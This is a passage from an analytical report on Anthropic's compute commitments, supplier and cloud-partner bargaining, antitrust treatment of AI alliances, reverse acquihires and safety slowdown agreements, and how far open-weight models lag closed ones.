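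Some suppliers have promised Anthropic more money, with conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. In the March agreement, Google offered up to $20 billion, available until the end of 2030 if Anthropic met revenue targets and conditions in its computing contracts with third parties. Google's purchase at the listing probably reduced that maximum to about $10 billion.

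Rijo reports that Broadcom's notes, which pay for chip rent, carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent during a breach. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. At 9 percent, $1 billion of rent would become about $1.56 billion of debt after five years.

These terms reward growth. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and its revenue fell, it could lose access to Google's funding just when it needed the money. The risk is fairly small for now, because Anthropic has usually exceeded the revenue targets and has a lot of cash from the listing.

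The partners' shares carry no votes, so they cannot vote for faster growth. The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes comes from a single special share, which pays no dividends and is held by the founders' company. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust that elects most of the directors is supposed to balance that purpose with profit, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

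Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he describes as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Employees have their own class of voting stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. The company's commitment to safety therefore depends mostly on the founders, at least until so many of them have left that the trust takes over.

### What the commitments add up to

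In the autumn of 2026, press reports put Anthropic's computing commitments at from $417 billion to about $900 billion. The figures differ mainly because the reports count different contracts and because Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October filing.

The lowest figure, $417 billion, covers leases of computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Kahn's $475 billion covers purchases of cloud computing. The two figures do not seem to overlap, and they add up to $892 billion. That is close to the first total Anthropic published for purchases and leases combined, which was $895.4 billion on 2 November. The total had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

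Much of the lease total is recent. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion (Sean) | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $417 billion (Hoffman and colleagues) | Leases of computing and infrastructure |
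| $475 billion (Kahn) | Purchases of cloud computing, including up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX |
| $542 billion to $567 billion (Forlini) | The $417 billion, plus extra Google TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| About $750 billion (Kahn) | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion (Mowshowitz) | An estimate of everything, from before Anthropic published a total |
| $900.9 billion (EconoTimes) | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |

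The last figure is the best measure of how much Anthropic has committed, but the actual amount could be higher or lower. The figure leaves out the extra TPU capacity, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. But either side can end the SpaceX lease early, so counting it in full would overstate what Anthropic has to pay. The three minimums in the first row are the firmest commitments. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference.

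The payments run until 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic needs a little revenue growth to pay its computing bills through 2030 and keep its other spending at the recent level. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised somewhat less than $120 billion from the listing and the private sale. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion more, for a total of roughly $540 billion. After the computing bills, that would leave about $20 billion a year for staff, sales and everything else, a little less than it has recently spent on them.

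So Anthropic could stop growing for four years and still nearly cover its costs, but it could not afford a large fall in revenue. That matters for the founders' argument because a developer that delays a model while its competitors release theirs may lose customers quickly, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay for the computing capacity it orders if demand disappoints. He added that if it orders too little, its customers may go to competitors. Anthropic has since ordered much more capacity, though its revenue has also grown greatly.

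### Bargaining with several suppliers

OpenAI has depended much more heavily than Anthropic on one supplier. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's commitments to Google, SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft give a concentration index of about 2,760, equivalent to between three and four suppliers of equal size. This figure somewhat understates Anthropic's dependence on Google because it leaves out the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom.

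Having several suppliers helps Anthropic most when it wants new capacity. Its software can run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can ask the suppliers to bid against one another. OpenAI could not credibly do that while it was tied to Azure, and DeepMind still cannot.

The advantage is much smaller for capacity that Anthropic has already ordered. If it moved $5 billion of work from Amazon to Google and fell $5 billion short of its minimum spend with Amazon, it would pay Google for the work and still owe Amazon the $5 billion. Until it has met its minimums, threatening to take its work elsewhere gives it little leverage. OpenAI has a similar problem with the $250 billion it promised to spend on Azure.

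Anthropic accepts these terms partly because short-term computing capacity is expensive. It says this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. That spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

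A general shortage of chips weakens Anthropic's position even if it has many suppliers, because all of them are short at once. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a developer with an outside option of 10 got 45 out of a joint gain of 100, because its supplier's outside option was only 20. Suppose a developer with several suppliers has an outside option of 30, but a shortage means that its supplier could earn 60 by renting the machines to someone else. The developer gets:

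(100 + 30 − 60) ÷ 2 = 35

During the shortage, the developer with several suppliers does worse than the developer with poor alternatives did in normal times. Without the shortage, its supplier's outside option would return to 20 and the developer would get 55. Having several suppliers therefore helps a developer a good deal when there is spare capacity, but Anthropic has done much of its buying during a shortage.

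The suppliers' shares in Anthropic only slightly weaken their incentive to charge it more. If Google charged Anthropic $100 more, Google's 13.4 percent stake would lose roughly $13 in value, leaving Google about $87 better off.

Anthropic depends on the same companies to reach customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud providers take a fee and can see its prices and commercial terms across their platforms. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". But because it has three such channels, no single provider can cut it off from business customers, whereas until recently OpenAI had to sell mainly through Azure.

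Anthropic hopes to reduce its dependence on cloud providers through its Anthropic Direct programme, under which partners secure land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic owns very little of this equipment, having spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. The programme could free it from paying the cloud providers' margins and from some of their scrutiny. However, some of its power contracts last 20 years and its chip leases only five, so it may still be paying for electricity long after it has returned the chips.

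### One investor in two rivals

Anthropic also warns that its cloud providers may give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and a much smaller stake in Anthropic. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

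Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies. Such an investor gains less when one of them takes business from the other. Amazon's gain or loss as a shareholder is:

(its share of Anthropic × the change in Anthropic's profit) + (its share of OpenAI × the change in OpenAI's profit)

Suppose that Amazon owns 5 percent of OpenAI, an invented figure, as well as 14.6 percent of Anthropic. Anthropic cuts its prices and takes business that earned OpenAI $100 in profit. Anthropic's own profit rises by only $40, because customers keep the rest as savings. As a shareholder, Amazon gains $5.84 through Anthropic and loses $5 through OpenAI, a net gain of 84 cents. If OpenAI did the same to Anthropic, Amazon would gain $2 and lose $14.60, a net loss of $12.60.

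The best-known evidence that this affects competition comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership had raised US ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the same industry and found no such effect. The evidence is contested even for airlines, whose shared investors could vote.

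Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, so its shareholding would matter only if it could influence the company in some other way. As a supplier, it could offer scarce chips on better terms to whichever developer competed less aggressively. It could also set conditions for new funding, or use what it learned about both developers' plans to decide how to treat them. Anthropic's founders seem unlikely to compete less hard to please Amazon without being asked, because they control the votes and gain far more from beating OpenAI.

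A partner without voting rights can still do Anthropic serious harm. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told US officials that researchers had used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks. The government then ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and its Mythos model, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) also traces the crackdown to a phone call from Jassy. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. The call is poor evidence that Amazon uses its influence to protect its investments, because its stake in Anthropic gave it a strong reason to keep quiet, and Jassy may simply have thought the model was dangerous.

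Common ownership would also have little effect if other developers could take the customers. Google, Meta and the makers of open-weight models could undercut Anthropic and OpenAI if both kept their prices high. Google's stake in Anthropic does little to discourage Google from undercutting it. If Google's Gemini took customers who had earned Anthropic $100 in profit, and Google made the same profit from them, Google would lose about $13 through its Anthropic shares and still gain about $87 overall.

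Amazon's interests as a supplier may also outweigh its interests as a shareholder. Anthropic has promised it at least $110 billion, and Amazon's contract with OpenAI is worth $138 billion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivalry makes each developer spend an extra $100 on computing without earning any more from customers. If Amazon supplies a third of that computing at a 30 percent profit, it gains $20, while its stakes in the two developers lose about $19.60. On these numbers, Amazon would have almost no financial reason to reduce the rivalry, and if it supplied a larger share of the computing, it would profit from more rivalry.

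## What competition authorities did about alliances and hired-away start-ups

Competition authorities took up the problem of alliances between cloud companies and AI developers more than two years before Amazon held stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was already asking whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. That year Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of three well-funded AI start-ups without buying the companies, and it was unclear whether merger law covered such deals.

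### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC can require companies to explain their business without accusing them of anything. Its technology staff used this power to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting FTC report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), relies mainly on what the five companies had submitted by September 2024. The staff did not collect evidence from competitors, and they took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

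Outsiders already knew that the developers spent much of their partners' money on those partners' computers. The staff added details from internal documents but removed most of the names. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or reserve substantially better models for its direct customers. One provider noted that it ran little risk in building machines for its partner developer, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money. It was therefore much less exposed to hold-up than the developer.

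The cloud providers also learned a lot from their partners. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on its partner's output. Another looked at weekly revenue figures. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company described these engineers as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. In return, the developers got discounts, technical support and access to business customers. These were internal documents, so they are good evidence of what the companies wanted. But the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given feature, so it is hard to tell how common each feature was.

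The staff warned of four possible harms:

- A cloud provider might limit the computing power available to its partner's competitors.
- The partnerships might concentrate scarce engineering talent in a few companies.
- Spending commitments, exclusivity and technical barriers might make it too expensive for a developer to change providers.
- A provider might use confidential information about its partner to build competing products.

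The first harm has not happened to the largest developers. Google supplies Anthropic and Meta, and Amazon supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller developers have more reason to complain. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign long contracts. In a shortage, the customers who promise the most money get the chips, so this can happen even if a provider does not deliberately favour its partner.

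The concern about switching costs looks more justified now than in 2025. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. Its current minimum averages about $11 billion a year, nearly fourteen times as much.

The study came out in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) thought its significance was uncertain, because the Trump administration put more emphasis on American dominance in AI. Microsoft did lose most of its exclusive rights over the next fifteen months, but through renegotiation with OpenAI, which by then had better offers from other companies.

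### Britain's test: influence, control and size

The CMA can investigate a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained enough control over the other. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* distinguishes three levels of control: material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's policy; de facto control, which is the ability to determine it; and full legal control, which is the highest level. According to *Open and shut*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Macfarlanes, moving up a level can also count as a merger, even if the investor has held its shares for years.

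The deal must also be large enough, which means that either the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold or the two companies together supply more than 25 percent of some product or service. The CMA considers whether the deal would substantially reduce competition only if these conditions are met.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA could no longer act on that, because it normally has only four months after a merger becomes public to begin an in-depth investigation. It therefore asked whether Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control. It had reason to suspect this after November 2023, when Microsoft's job offers helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive.

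In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. It considered Microsoft's investment, its role in governance, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology. The decision was close, and the CMA stressed that there was no "bright line" between material influence and control. It gave particular weight to changes that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had given up full exclusivity for a right of first refusal in January 2025, more than a year after the CMA began asking questions.

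An investor can therefore avoid a merger investigation by reducing its influence while the authority is still deciding. This may be good for competition, since the CMA might have asked for something similar after a full investigation. But the companies had made no commitments to the CMA, so they could have tightened the terms again and risked only a new inquiry. It is also unclear how much the CMA influenced the change, because OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was supplying.

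The test also fits the events of November 2023 poorly. Microsoft's power then came from its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which it could have made without owning any shares. Under merger law, authorities look for a lasting ability to direct a company, which is harder to show from a threat that works only during a crisis.

The CMA decided four related cases in 2024:

| Deal | Did the investor gain enough control? | Result |
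|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer (May) | No, Microsoft had no material influence | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection (September) | Yes, by taking over the team and its know-how | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic (September) | Left open, because the deal failed the size test | No jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic (November) | No, Google had no material influence | No jurisdiction |

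The law firm Weil pointed out that the cases also let the CMA consider whether contracts alone could bring influence. A developer that could get computing power from only one company might have to follow that company's wishes, regardless of who held its voting shares. This was hard to argue about Anthropic, which had two large suppliers, neither with voting shares. Anthropic's British business was also still too small to meet the size test in Amazon's case. It has grown so much since then that a similar deal would probably meet the test now.

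Microsoft's deal with Inflection was the only one of these that the CMA treated as a merger, although Microsoft bought no shares in the company. The CMA reasoned that a team that moves together, with its knowledge and a licence to its technology, is effectively a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, whose chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had struggled to gain more.

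The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but dropped the case in September 2024, after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to review deals below the usual size thresholds. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view that November but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to act. Since then the Commission has drafted new merger guidelines, its first overhaul in two decades, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). It also imposed emergency measures on Meta in its first AI case about abuse of a dominant position, and the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's software licensing. In dominance cases, an authority does not have to show that one company controls another, so these cases may be more useful against alliances than merger law has been.

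### Three start-ups that lost their leaders

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and a third founder. It raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. In March 2024 Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, where he became head of its consumer AI division. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Hoffman had an interest on both sides because he was also a director of Microsoft at the time.

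Adept, which was building AI that could operate office software, had raised more than $400 million and was valued at over $1 billion. In June 2024 its founders and about two thirds of its employees left for Amazon, which also licensed its technology. Adept's chief executive became head of one of Amazon's AI units. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for larger models.

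Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. Their service let users talk to invented characters, and investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the technology and brought both founders back. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later.

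Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that the service would continue and that the buyer would not receive the data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

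The winning bid was just over one percent of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier. This suggests that most of the company's value lay in its founders and technology, but the lawsuits must also have lowered the price. Google's deal did not cause all of those legal problems, since one of the best-known cases concerned a boy who died in February 2024, while Shazeer still ran the company.

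### Why hiring and licensing is not a merger, and why it works like one

In the United States, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size, then wait while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The threshold was $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Microsoft's and Google's payments were far above that amount, but the rule applies to purchases of shares or assets. Employees are not assets that a company owns, and they are free to change jobs. If the licence is not exclusive, the start-up also keeps its technology and can license it to others. Such deals, which lawyers call "reverse acquihires", often avoid formal merger review, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026).

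Hiring away a start-up's staff can have almost the same economic effect as a merger. The larger company gets the people and the technology, and the investors get money. The start-up continues to exist, but it stops developing frontier models and keeps few of the people who could have made it a competitor. The larger company can also leave behind debts, lawsuits and anything else it does not want, although it does not always escape the lawsuits. Some families who sued Character.AI also sued Google.

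Hiring away a start-up's staff differs in some ways from buying the company. An owner could stop the start-up from licensing its technology to others, while Microsoft could not stop Inflection from selling to other businesses. The staff who stay behind can try something new. Paying mainly for people is also riskier for the buyer, as Google found with Shazeer.

US officials began to take these deals more seriously in 2026. In January the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine whether companies used them to get around merger review, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. A week later, Commissioner Mark Meador said the FTC could examine a talent deal even if the companies had not notified the agency. In February a group of senators urged both antitrust agencies to act (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). One of their examples was Meta's 2025 deal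 with Scale AI, which prepares training data. Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive and bought 49 percent of the company's shares for about $14.3 billion. By March the FTC's head of antitrust thought such deals appeared to have no purpose except avoiding notification, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

A large company may want a start-up's researchers but not its products, and would then prefer hiring them to buying the start-up even if nobody reviewed mergers. The FTC would have trouble undoing such a deal, because a court can't order researchers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory. A notification requirement would work better, because the agencies could review the deal before anyone moved. Even then, a founder who could not sell might resign and take a job elsewhere.

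Stricter FTC rules against these deals would also lead fewer people to fund new developers. Some investors back AI start-ups partly because a large company may pay for the team if the business fails. The CMA's reasons for clearing the Inflection deal suggest that blocking it would not have saved a strong competitor.

### What happened to the money

The three companies had famous founders and plenty of money for start-ups, but not much for frontier AI developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost about $1 billion each, and that the cost would rise to between $5 billion and $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. All the money Inflection had raised would have paid for one model of the 2024 generation, with some left over, but only a fraction of a model of the next. One company told the FTC that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing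 models, and that alliances with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power.

Anthropic, which has several cloud partners, and xAI, which has an unusually rich founder, did get that far. These two successes and three failures do not give a reliable success rate, because all five companies are well known for what happened to them. But Inflection's case shows that a start-up can raise more than $1 billion and still have far less than it needs.

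Not all of the investors did badly. Google's payment to Character.AI was 2.7 times the company's last known valuation, while Microsoft's payments to Inflection were about a sixth of Inflection's last known valuation. A newcomer may therefore be able to raise money even if few people expect it to survive as an independent developer, as long as its backers believe that a larger company will want its staff.

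The main effect of the three deals was to reduce the number of companies that might have become frontier developers. A count of today's leaders misses this effect because none of the deals removed an existing frontier developer. Microsoft's deal may also have added some competition, because Suleyman's group built models that Microsoft now uses in place of OpenAI's for some tasks. But that competition comes from a company that was already one of the largest in AI, and it does not give customers the independent supplier that Inflection had hoped to become.

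### When competition law stands in the way of safety agreements

The authorities worried that developers and cloud companies were too close. Developers, meanwhile, have complained that competition law hinders them from cooperating with each other on safety. US law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

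Some forms of cooperation on safety restrict competition more than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Testing a competitor's model does little to reduce competition, but a joint pause restricts output by design because every participant promises to delay a product that customers want.

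Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance in 2024, the same year the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on working with competitors. But developers have cooperated in some ways without special permission. In 2025, six companies arranged to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The law seems to be a serious obstacle mainly to agreements on the pace of development.

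Such an agreement became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

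The plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement, and public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of one. Amodei had also written that the US government would need to mediate or at least enable such talks, which suggests he did not think the companies had already agreed on anything. But the suit gives developers a reason to be careful about discussing a slowdown, even in public.

Courts and officials have good reason to be suspicious of an agreement to slow down, because it could save the participants a lot of money. If Anthropic had spent a fifth less on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, it would have saved nearly $2 billion. A developer that cut its research alone might lose customers to its competitors, but if all of them cut research together, none would fall behind. For that reason, an agreement could make AI safer, but a cartel with no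 interest in safety might want the same agreement.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. A developer that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

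Some proposals would permit only the exchange of information. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It concerns how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Warning a competitor about an attack does not require anyone to delay a product, so an exemption of this kind carries little danger for customers if it does not cover prices and business plans.

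The developers have sought much more, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

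Whether an exemption would protect the leading developers from newcomers depends on whom the slowdown covers. If only the four largest companies slowed down, Meta, Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models would have time to catch up. If the rules also bound everyone else, the leaders would keep their lead. A slowdown that left out the leaders' closest followers would do less for safety, so an effective agreement is also more likely to protect the companies that wrote it.

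The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but favoured guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement they have described to it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought that existing law left developers more room than the debate implied.

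A review letter could work well for joint testing or a shared safety standard, and the agencies could refuse one for a plan that went too far. It would protect developers much less if they agreed to slow down, because customers could still sue. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make AI safe. If a law set the pace, developers would not need to agree on one, and a public authority would decide when the danger had passed.

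## Developers that publish their model weights

An agreement among the leading American developers to slow down would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, which let anyone download the trained parameters, or weights, of their models. People with the weights can run the model on their own machines, or pay any cloud company to run it, without asking the developer. Supporters of open-weight models see them as a better check on the leading developers than another company like xAI, because no single owner controls a model that anyone can copy.

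*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that releasing a model's weights does not make it open source, which also requires the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can run and adapt these models but could not train the next version themselves.

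### What a free model does to prices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a closed model do a certain job is worth 100 to a company. If an open model does the job equally well, and renting machines to run it costs 10, nobody will pay more than 10 for the closed one. If the open model does the job badly, so that the result is worth only 40, the company gains 40 − 10 = 30 by using it. It will then pay up to 70 for the closed model, which also leaves it with a gain of 30. As long as the open model is worth running at all:

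Highest price for the closed model = cost of running the open model + (value of the closed model's work − value of the open model's work)

If the open model can't do the job, the company has no free alternative, and the closed developer can charge up to 100 unless another closed developer undercuts it. Open models therefore hold prices down mostly for work they can already do. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives a similar account, in which costs fall steeply when an open model becomes good enough for a task, but the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks".

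Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, found one open model in the summer of 2026 that scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index, at 30 percent of the price. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, so many customers were still paying for the closed model. A model can score nearly as well on average and still do much worse on the hardest tasks. Mozilla also put closed models' lead in the length of task they can complete at about 4.4 months, and found that this length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Either kind would be adequate for work that would take a skilled person less than eight hours.

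A free model does much less to limit the leaders' advantage in capability, because a developer that stays four months behind never overtakes them. The developer also has trouble paying for its next model, because other companies can sell access to the current one and push the price down towards the cost of running it. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expected open models to win repetitive automation work, but thought closed developers might pull ahead by training on feedback from their users.

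Some followers may also depend on the leaders for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, and that Moonshot denied it. Distillation can help a developer catch up cheaply, but it is a poor way to overtake the stronger model.

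Price competition of this kind may also make the leading developers hurry. If a free model will soon do everything their current models do, they can earn high margins only on what is new. In one formal model of AI races, however, developers slow down when they share their findings, although publishing weights without the data or training code shares only some of those findings.

### From Llama to Kimi and Ergo

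Meta was the best-known publisher of weights in the early years. It released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, which SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases lists eleven between then and August 2026, none of them from Meta. Ten came from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI.

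Meta's position in 2026 is less clear. Lambert classes both Llama and Meta's newer Muse family as open weights, but does not distinguish between the Muse models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) names Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model in December 2026, so either Meta has kept its strongest Muse models closed or they are weaker than Ergo. Companies that had built products on Llama could keep using it, but Meta had no obligation to give them its later models.

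DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed how much a free model could undercut a leader. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, reports that the organisation's Ege Erdil described R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November.

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. The company can give a model away more easily than a start-up can, because customers may rent Amazon's machines to run it. Ergo could in principle take business from Anthropic, in which Amazon owns shares, but it is six months behind and so not much of a threat to Anthropic's best products.

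### How far behind they are

To measure the lag, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as each open model on a general index. The table gives the number of days between the closed model's release and the release of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
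| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend, and they make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. If Moonshot were the only open developer and released a model every six months, each 64 days behind, its lag would reach about 246 days just before each release and average roughly five months. In practice, several developers release open models at different times, which shortens the wait for a better one. Epoch AI's average lag has risen from three months in October 2025 to four. Raschka adds that closed developers may have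 reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The lag also depends on the test. The longer lag in cybersecurity, six to seven months, is Barry's estimate for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had broadly held (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

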